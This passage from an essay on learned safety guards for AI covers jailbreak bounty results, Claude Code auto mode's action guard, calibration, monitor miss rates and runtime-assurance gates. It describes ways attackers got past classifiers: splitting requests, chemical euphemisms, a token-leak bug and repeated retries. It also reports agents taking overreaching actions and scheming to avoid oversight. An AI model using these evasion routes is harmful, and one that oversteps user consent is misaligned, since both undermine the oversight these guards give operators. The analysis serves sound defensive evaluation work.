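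*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Anthropic's 2025 work, describes a flaw in simpler training methods. If half of the training texts that share a beginning are harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that beginning towards 0.5, even when the beginning is harmless. The paper's method gives the most weight to the tokens where the guard's harm score is highest, so training barely penalises a low score on a harmless beginning. It also averages the score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't make the guard stop an answer.

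Other developers train streaming guards on labels that mark where in a text the harm occurs. These labels take more work to produce than one label per text. *NExT-Guard* (2026) lists Qwen's streaming version among the guards trained this way. The Qwen team reports that this version is modestly less accurate than the one that reads the whole answer.

Streaming adds another piece of software that can fail. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its first guards, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The guard had flagged the harmful answers, but a bug let the service send up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

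### Probes and cascades

A separate guard model has to process text that the guarded model has already processed. A probe avoids most of this duplication. As the guarded model handles each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

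where $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe did surprisingly well for such a simple method. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, whose attacks were not in the training examples. The best probe missed a harmful answer in about 1.4% of the exchanges. That was better than the smaller of two separate guard models and almost as good as the larger one, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the developer has to train a new one for each new model.

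A cascade also saves computation by having a small, fast check examine everything and pass only suspicious items to a slower, more thorough one. Since the first check doesn't refuse anything, the developer can set its threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. OpenAI has used a cascade for biology, with a fast first model that determines only whether a message is about biology.

If two checks use $c_1$ and $c_2$ of compute per item, and the first escalates a fraction $f$ of the traffic to the second, the average compute per item is $c_1 + f c_2$. In an early cascade by Cunningham and colleagues, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of the traffic. The average was $0.33c_2 + 0.10c_2$, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second check on everything. The first check accounted for most of that, so they later replaced it with a probe. The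 drawback of any cascade is that the second check never runs on anything the first one misses.

### Two generations of Anthropic's guards

The first version of the guards that Sharma and colleagues tested was much too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers estimate that 183 people spent about 4,700 hours in total attacking it, with bounties of up to \$15,000 on offer. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions.

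The later version, with thresholds suitable for customers, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. These figures made the method look practical, but the study tested this version only against automated attacks and with a policy that covered only chemical weapons. With the original, broader policy, the improved guards refused about 1.74% of traffic.

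Attackers later found ways around guards that check prompts and answers separately. They split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or had the model call chemicals "food flavorings" so that its answer could be understood only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. They then reduced the computation it needed by arranging checks in a cascade, and later by using a probe as the first check. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

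| System | Guard's computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate prompt and answer guards | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

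Anthropic advertises the last system as 40 times cheaper, which is relative to the exchange classifier. Compared with the older design, it is about 29 times cheaper. The paper also contrasts its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073%, so most of that apparent improvement doesn't come from the new architecture. (These rates count every refusal, including correct ones, so the false alarms can only be rarer.)

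The evidence is weaker that the last system is harder to break than that it uses less compute. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. There would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if every attempt were independent, and attempts by the same person surely aren't. The guarded models, questions and bounties also changed between rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, with considerable effort and automated tools.

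Successful attacks can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they disguised the questions using two of the attackers' methods, its score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two methods worries them because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage.

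### A guard on a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. This is a reasonable guard as long as people read the requests. Users accepted 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many had stopped paying close attention. Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a learned guard. Anthropic introduced it earlier in 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August.

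Fixed rules allow the safest actions, such as reading files. A language model judges the rest, using the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a policy that users can adjust. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk it into approving something. It also does not receive the results of earlier tool calls, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. The guard therefore can't tell where the agent got a value. If the agent deletes "job abc123", for example, the guard can't tell whether the agent found that name in a database or made it up.

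The check is itself a cascade. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model considers the same input again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic published its own measurements for both stages:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
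|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the guard had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the guard treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

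False alarms do less harm here than in a chat, because when the guard blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic defends the change by comparing the guard with people. It describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved commands while working on coding tasks. At one point the software replaced a routine request with a plainly dangerous one. The testers rejected 13.6% of these dangerous requests, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests rejected only about 5%. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers protecting their own code would probably do better. But Anthropic's users approve 97% of real requests,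 and they probably don't read all of them carefully.

Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The guard's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it in response. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never had access to, which makes the improvement more credible. A second company, Trajectory Labs, planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. That result is only weak evidence that the guard works, because just 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without it.

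Results depend heavily on which actions a test includes. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

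## How often learned guards are wrong

Most published error rates for guards come from the companies that developed them, as with Anthropic's figures for auto mode. Outside researchers can compare guards more fairly by running them all on the same items. In these tests, error rates vary widely between guards, and the same guard can do well on one set of harmless prompts and badly on another.

### Opposite mistakes on the same items

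*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) compares four dedicated guards with six general-purpose language models given only an instruction to act as guards. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, which include chatbot answers, jailbreak attempts, remarks about social groups and everyday moral judgments. Half the items from each dataset are harmful, so a model can't score well by flagging everything. Hu didn't test the dedicated guards on the moral judgments, which they aren't built to make.

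| System | Type | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | General | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | General | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | General | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | General | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
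| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |

Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence about how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo 2 flagged few harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, including "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools".

Both of these extremes depend partly on how Hu posed the question. The general models chose between (A) "flag" and (B) "do not flag". Swapping the letters on three of the datasets cut Llama's average false alarm rate on them from 88% to 37%. On the moral judgments, the swap cut the share of harmful items OLMo missed from 80% to 2%, but raised its false alarm rate from 3% to 73%. A general model with a short instruction is therefore a risky guard, because a trivial change to the prompt can switch it from missing most harmful items to flagging most harmless ones.

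The dedicated guards all raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, which flagged 33% of the harmless items in the same six datasets. Their miss rates were less consistent. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed most of the harmful items in a dataset with 14 categories. An operator who wants all 14 blocked would count these misses as errors, but ShieldGemma's developers might not. WildGuard had the best balance between false alarms and misses, though its training data overlaps with one of the six datasets.

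The general models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably do better. But GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu tested for reference, still missed 19% of the harmful items and flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

### How the test set changes the score

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers more guards and 7,232 prompts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA and describes it as independent. NVIDIA's Nemotron guards are among those compared.

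The headline result is an F1 score averaged over three datasets. F1 depends on how much of a dataset is harmful as well as on the guard. A guard that misses 10% of harmful items and blocks 10% of harmless ones would score 90 on a dataset that is half harmful. One of the three datasets, ToxicChat, contains real chatbot prompts, and only about 7% of them are toxic. The same guard would score 56 there, because its false alarms would outnumber the toxic prompts it caught.

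For this reason, Artificial Analysis also reports the two kinds of error separately. Some guards caught more harmful prompts than others but also blocked more harmless ones, and the company concludes that no guard is best for every product. The test covers prompts but not answers. Some guards need a written policy, which Artificial Analysis supplied, so a different policy might change their ranking.

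False alarm rates depend heavily on which harmless items a test includes. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 guards, including their own, on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The largest version of ShieldGemma blocked 2% of them, WildGuard 23%, and the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian 72%. But WildGuard blocked at most 3% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of attempts to override a chatbot's instructions.

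### Measuring overconfidence

A mistake does less damage if the guard's score shows that it was unsure, because the operator can have someone check the verdict. This works only if the scores are calibrated. Confidence here means the probability the guard gives to the label it chose, so a guard that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.1 is 90% confident in its verdict of "safe".

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a guard's verdicts into groups by confidence. For each group, they compare the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

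$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in group $m$ and $N$ is the total.

Suppose the airline tests its guard on 100 messages. The guard averages 95% confidence on 60 of its verdicts, and 48 of these (80%) are right. It averages 70% confidence on the other 40, and 26 of these (65%) are right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$, or 11%.

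A low ECE doesn't make a guard accurate. On a test set that is half harmful, a guard that called everything safe with 50% confidence would have an ECE of zero. In Hu's test, OLMo had one of the lowest ECEs, at 12.7%, and the highest miss rate. A guard's overall ECE can also hide large differences between types of items. Llama's ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it was confident in its false alarms.

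*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guards on twelve datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. For example, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts on one dataset with more than 90% confidence. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for checking prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for checking answers (MD-Judge).

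ECE varies widely around these averages. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on another. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9% to 37% depending on which model had written the answers it was checking. Deliberate evasion can also make a guard's confidence less reliable. WildGuard's ECE was 35% on prompts written to get past safeguards.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfidence. It divides the guard's logits by a number $T$ before converting them into a probability. For a guard with the labels "unsafe" and "safe", this gives

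$$P_T(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z_u - z_s}{T}\right).$$

If the logits differ by 4.6, the guard is 99% confident. Dividing by $T = 4$ reduces the difference to 1.15 and the confidence to 76%. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest average loss on labelled examples that were not in the training data, using the same loss as in training. A value above 1 means the guard was overconfident.

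Dividing by a positive number can't change which label has the higher probability, so every verdict stays the same at a threshold of 0.5. At any other threshold, some verdicts will change unless the operator adjusts the threshold to match.

For the six general models, Hu found that the best values of $T$ ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Mistral's, for example, fell from about 20% to 3.5%.

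Liu and colleagues found much less improvement for dedicated guards. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The models were different, but the data used to choose $T$ is a more likely explanation. Hu chose $T$ on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, so both came from the same datasets. Liu and colleagues chose $T$ on one dataset and applied it to all the others. An airline that chooses $T$ using its own customers' messages can therefore expect a result closer to Hu's, as long as the messages don't change much. The messages it uses should also contain about the same proportion of violations as live traffic, which will be far less than half.

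Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labelled examples. They gave each guard a blank message, measured its bias towards "safe" or "unsafe", and corrected its other scores accordingly. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, but raised it on answers for seven of nine.

### A guard that scores the text instead of the label

Changing how the guard is built may also reduce overconfidence. Most guards learn to predict a single label, and Lek and colleagues argue that this encourages them to rely on a few telltale words. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in a text and measures how well a language model can fill them in, once when told that the text is safe and once when told that it is unsafe. The score for a text $x$ is

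$$s = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}),$$

and $\sigma(s)$ is the probability that the text is unsafe. The guard repeats this with three random choices of hidden words, so each check takes six runs of the model instead of one.

| Guard | Average ECE on seven datasets |
|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% |
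| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% |

The results for Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, both released in 2025, show that poor calibration has persisted in newer guards. The evidence for LLaDA-Guard is weaker because its developers ran the comparison and its lead over Llama Guard 3 is less than one percentage point. They found that the new scoring method was more accurate than a version of LLaDA-Guard that uses the same weights but predicts the label directly. They didn't compare the calibration of the two versions, so the better calibration may come from the model or its training data rather than the scoring method.

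ECEs from different papers aren't directly comparable either. On the same OpenAI dataset, WildGuard had an ECE of 34% in the study by Liu and colleagues and 21% in the one by Lek and colleagues.

### Sending unsure cases to a person

Calibration matters when a guard passes its unsure cases to a person. Suppose the airline's software sends a clerk every verdict with less than 90% confidence. If the guard is more than 90% confident in most of its verdicts, right or wrong, the clerk will see few of its mistakes. Temperature scaling with $T = 4$ lowers the confidence of the verdict from 99% to 76%, so the clerk gets to check it.

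Calibrated scores also let the airline calculate a threshold for blocking. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, blocking is cheaper whenever the probability of a violation is above $1/(1+9)$, or 10%. An overconfident guard might give a score of 2% to a group of messages, 15% of which break the policy, and the airline would wrongly let them all through.

Temperature scaling can't fix a guard that is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct verdicts, because scaling doesn't change how the items rank by confidence. To test how useful that ranking is, Hu removed the items with the lowest confidence, as if setting them aside for human review, and measured the error rate on the rest.

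| Model | Error rate, no review | After removing the least confident 20% | After removing the least confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Removing half of the items cut Qwen's error rate on the rest by two thirds, but OLMo's by less than a quarter. OLMo's low ECE is therefore a poor guide to how well its confidence identifies its errors. Hu also averaged the remaining error rate over every possible share of human review. Three of the dedicated guards averaged 7% to 9%, better than the 14% for the average general model, but ShieldGemma averaged 17%.

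Few operators could pay people to read half of their traffic, so the results for 20% are more realistic. Reviewers can also make frequent mistakes, as the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study did, and the table leaves these out.

### Kinds of harm missing from the training data

Developers often test a guard on a random sample held out from the data they collected, so the training and test examples come from the same sources and cover the same kinds of harm. A harder test leaves a whole dataset, or a whole kind of harm, out of the training data. Outsiders have difficulty running this test on published guards because developers don't always disclose their training data.

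In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by training their own guards. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a training set of about 85,000 conversations that deliberately leaves out seven kinds of failure. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless conversations similar to those in training, then tested it on the seven missing kinds. The results below are for a guard based on Gemma 2 9B, alone and with two novelty detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is.

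| Kind of failure | Caught by guard alone | Caught with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid oversight | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Using tools secretly | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
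| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |

(The paper's own averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, are higher because they include the familiar failures.)

A guard that caught nine in ten familiar failures therefore missed more than two thirds of the unfamiliar ones. Companies train commercial guards on much more varied data, so these miss rates don't apply to them. Part of the result reflects a gap in the policy. Nothing in the training data indicated that insecure code was forbidden, so the guard may have had no basis for flagging it. A real guard has the same problem when its developers fail to anticipate a kind of harm.

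### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One of the two detectors measures a new conversation's perplexity, using a language model trained on the harmless conversations. The other uses the guard's activations. It calculates their Mahalanobis distance from the activations for harmless training conversations:

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}.$$

$a$ is the list of activations for the new conversation, $\mu$ is the average list for the training conversations, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. A difference between $a$ and $\mu$ adds more to the distance if it is in a direction in which the training conversations hardly vary.

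Feng and colleagues add the detector's score to the guard's:

$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is set to the largest value that doesn't reduce the number of familiar failures the guard catches. The perplexity detector works well on flattery, where many words are unusual. It works less well when an agent lies about a tool, because only a few words are unusual and averaging over the whole conversation hides them.

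Harmless inputs can be unfamiliar too. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 11% when combined with the perplexity detector and 98% when combined with both detectors. The perplexity detector alone provided about five of the eight percentage points gained on unfamiliar failures, so using it without the other detector looks like the better tradeoff.

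Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the distance detector's data cut the guard's false alarm rate with that detector from 98% to 8%, and the guard still caught as many failures. This fix needs little data, but someone has to notice each new kind of harmless input and collect examples of it. Until then, the airline would turn away nearly everyone who wrote in Swahili.

Feng and colleagues also tried remedies other than novelty detection. Training five guards and using the highest of their scores didn't help, because the five scores were nearly always alike. Larger guards did better, but a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and added detectors did at least as well as a guard about 20 times its size without them.

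More varied training data helped guards catch some kinds of failure. The researchers trained guards on six of the seven missing kinds of failure and tested them on the seventh. A guard might do better only because one of the six kinds resembles the seventh, so they also trained separate guards on one extra kind each and counted every failure that at least one of them caught. The guard trained on all six caught many more cases of scheming and secret tool use than the separate guards did together. The results were similar for most of the other kinds, so a developer can't rely on variety alone.

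### When nearby text changes the verdict

An input can also become unfamiliar because of the text around it. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless documents changes a guard's verdict. The study used three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were instructed to act as guards. Each guard judged 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages that a search program had selected for the question.

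Adding the passages changed 10.9% of the guards' verdicts on average, from about 3% for the least affected guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Of these changes, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. When the guards judged chatbots' answers instead of questions, the passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts.

The passages mostly pushed the guards towards "safe". They changed about 14% of the verdicts on harmless questions that sound dangerous, but only a third of those changes were from right to wrong. The effect on questions was therefore similar to raising the guards' threshold for flagging, with more misses and fewer false alarms.

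She and her colleagues then varied the number and relevance of the passages. A single passage changed many verdicts, and using up to ten changed only slightly more. For three guards, five random passages changed fewer verdicts on questions than five relevant passages did, but for the other two they changed more. They conclude that even one irrelevant document makes guards markedly worse. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because their single-document tests used relevant documents.

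Neither of the two remedies tested helped much. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. The smaller gpt-oss-20b often used up its output limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. On questions, telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five guards, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes went from right to wrong.

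An airline could avoid much of the problem by checking the customer's question before adding any documents. But that check would miss harmful instructions hidden in a document, so the documents would need a separate check.

A guard's verdict on an answer can also depend too much on the question. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 harmless answers with a harmless question and then with a harmful one. With the harmful question, Qwen3Guard flagged the same answers 42 percentage points more often, WildGuard 31 points and LLaDA-Guard 6. A guard with this fault might block a chatbot's refusal because the customer's request was harmful. ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard hardly changed their verdicts, and both use separate instructions for checking questions and answers.

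Hiding the question from the guard isn't a general solution, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own.

### Errors in the labels

All these error rates measure disagreement with a dataset's labels, and the labels can be wrong or reflect a different policy. Hu had two recent language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 25 items from each of six datasets without seeing the original labels. On five datasets, the models agreed with nearly all the labels. On the sixth, Aegis, the published agreement scores imply that GPT-5.5 disagreed with about four of the 25 labels and Claude with about five, although the two models almost always agreed with each other. This suggests some of the Aegis labels are wrong or follow an unusual policy. But 25 items is a small sample, and the two models may make the same mistakes.

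Wrong labels can make a good guard look bad. If a guard is wrong on a fraction $e$ of items and the labels are wrong on a fraction $r$, and the two kinds of error are independent, the measured error rate is

$$e(1-r) + r(1-e).$$

A guard with a true error rate of 4%, tested with labels that are wrong 10% of the time, has a measured error rate of 13.2%. The measured rate can also fall below the true rate if the developer trained the guard on labels from the same annotators, because the guard learns their mistakes and the test counts those mistakes as correct.

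Researchers also remove disputed items from some tests, which makes the tests easier than real traffic. In ToxiGen, one of the datasets Hu used, people rated each statement's toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu counted ratings of 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and left out statements rated 3. Lek and colleagues used only the alarming-sounding prompts that annotators had labelled "harmless" and left out those labelled "controversial".

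Some disagreements have no correct answer until the operator sets a policy. For instance, the best setting for Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label depended on whether the test set followed a strict or a permissive policy. If the airline hasn't decided whether its chatbot may discuss giving a dog a herbal calming treat before a flight, two careful annotators can label the same message differently. A sensible test would have several people label a sample of the airline's own messages using its written policy. Where they disagree, the airline can clarify the policy before counting those cases as the guard's errors.

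## From the error of one check to the risk of a running system

A guard's miss rate and false alarm rate describe a single check. The harm a running system lets through also depends on how common violations are, how many attempts each user or agent gets, and whether the guard still behaves as it did in testing.

### Rare violations and frequent false alarms

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard misses 5% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. None of the ten systems in Hu's comparison had both rates this low.

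| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | About 5,000 |
| Let through | 5 | About 994,900 |

The guard raises about 5,095 alarms, and 95 of them are right, which is less than 2%. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the guard has miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

On a test set that is half harmful, 99.5% of the same guard's alarms would be right.

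Even if the guard stopped all 100 harmful requests, still only 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 10,500.

This matters most when people review the alarms. At one minute each, a clerk would need about 85 hours to review them all, and would see more than 50 harmless requests for every harmful one. Someone in that position may well start approving everything. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, warns of a similar problem in plants and utilities, where false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It advises operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

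At five misses per million requests, a service with a million requests a day would have about 1,800 misses a year. A 5% failure rate would fall within the range for the lowest safety integrity level, but that range is for safeguards needed about once a year, and this guard is needed 100 times a day.

The example also gives each harmful request only one attempt. A person or an agent that a guard has blocked can try again.

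### Retries

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, study systems in which one program proposes actions and a gate checks them. The proposing program could be a language model or a robot's planner. Suppose that all of its proposals are unsafe, and that the gate wrongly admits each one with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. The probability that at least one gets through in $k$ tries is

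$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k.$$

| Tries | Gate wrongly admits 5% | Gate wrongly admits 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

In Wan and colleagues' example, the gate checks each proposal against a different noisy measurement. If it rejects one proposal, the planner submits the next, and the robot carries out the first that passes. An unsafe proposal can eventually pass this way even if the planner isn't designed to defeat the gate. A chatbot that generates 50 answers and sends one that its guard accepts runs the same risk.

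Coding agents also retry. If the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode applied independently to each try, an agent that proposed three overreaching actions would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Auto mode limits such retries by making the agent ask the user after three blocks in a row.

Retries don't add risk if the gate's errors are fully dependent, meaning that it is wrong about all the proposals or none of them. This is true of a deterministic check of the same item against the same facts. If the airline's code rejects the cancellation of a ticket once, it will also reject it on the fiftieth try, unless the booking record has changed. A learned guard with no randomness will also repeat its verdict on identical text, but it may give a different one if the request is reworded.

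Real guards probably fall somewhere in between, since a guard that misses one wording of a request is more likely to miss a similar one. Without any assumption about dependence, the risk can be as high as $k\alpha$, up to 100%. At 5% per try, 20 tries could make a failure certain. By this cautious bound, an operator who allows at most 50 tries and wants a total risk of no more than 5% needs a gate with at most a 0.1% chance of wrongly admitting a request per try. A limit on tries doesn't help much if a blocked user can open a new account and start again.

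### A guarantee that survives a change of model

Developers often replace language models and would like to do so without repeating the whole safety argument each time. Wan and colleagues conclude that this is possible only if every action a gate would admit at a given moment is safe, not just the one the model proposes.

An action counts as safe here if it keeps the system within its limits and leaves the fallback usable. The fallback is a separately verified mode, such as a controlled stop, that takes over when the gate rejects a proposed action.

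An unsafe action can get past the gate only if it is in the admitted set, so the risk is at most the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. The risk can be as high as that probability, because the worst possible proposer would pick an unsafe action whenever the set contained one. A guarantee that holds for every proposer must therefore cover every action in the set.

For a system that runs for $T$ steps, let $\alpha_t$ be an upper limit on the probability that the admitted set contains an unsafe action at step $t$. Let $\eta$ be an upper limit on the probability that the design's other assumptions fail, such as the assumption that the fallback works. Then

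$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta.$$

If the limit is one in a million at each of 10,000 steps, the limits sum to 1%. The proposer doesn't appear in the formula, so the developer can retrain or replace it, even during a run. A worse model will trigger the fallback more often, but the limit on violations stays the same.

A rule can meet this condition. Suppose the airline takes the customer's identity from a login session and admits only cancellations of that customer's own tickets. The booking database then determines which cancellations are in the admitted set, whatever the agent writes. A learned guard's admitted set contains every conversation and tool call the guard would let through. If the guard misses 5% of harmful items in tests, that set almost certainly contains some harmful ones, so $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. The guard may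 still stop most of a particular agent's bad calls, but the airline has to measure that again when it changes the agent.

The guarantee also requires that nothing bypass the gate. If the proposer can reach a tool directly with probability $p$, the risk is at least $p$ times the share of its proposals that are unsafe. Wan and colleagues also count some shortcuts inside the gate as bypasses, such as skipping the check when the model reports high confidence, since a bad model could report high confidence every time. Auto mode avoids a similar weakness by withholding the agent's explanations from the guard.

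Wan and colleagues recommend making the gate deterministic, so that the only statistical error is in estimating the facts. The gate admits only actions that are safe in every state the measurements can't rule out. More precise measurements rule out more states, so the gate can admit more actions.

The measurements all have to be right at the same time. Suppose a robot has 13 independent sensor readings, each with a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. The chance that all 13 ranges contain their true values is $0.95^{13}$, or about 51%.

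The paper is an early draft, but its argument is easy to check. The Simplex architecture, an older design with a verified fallback controller, is a special case of it. The main difficulty is that the theorem assumes someone knows which actions are safe in each state, and it gives no method for finding out. An engineer may be able to calculate which speeds are safe for a robot arm, but nobody can do the same for every answer a chatbot might give. Wan and colleagues also point out that their condition isn't necessary for safety itself, because an action that nobody can certify may turn out to be harmless.

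### Situations a guard can't tell apart

A gate can't keep unsafe actions out of the set without refusing legitimate ones if it lacks the information to distinguish the two. Wan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors that result. Consider two situations that call for different decisions. At the airline, these could be an owner who asks to cancel her ticket and an impostor who asks to cancel the same one. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the guard refuses the owner, and $\alpha$ the probability that it admits the impostor. Then

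$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

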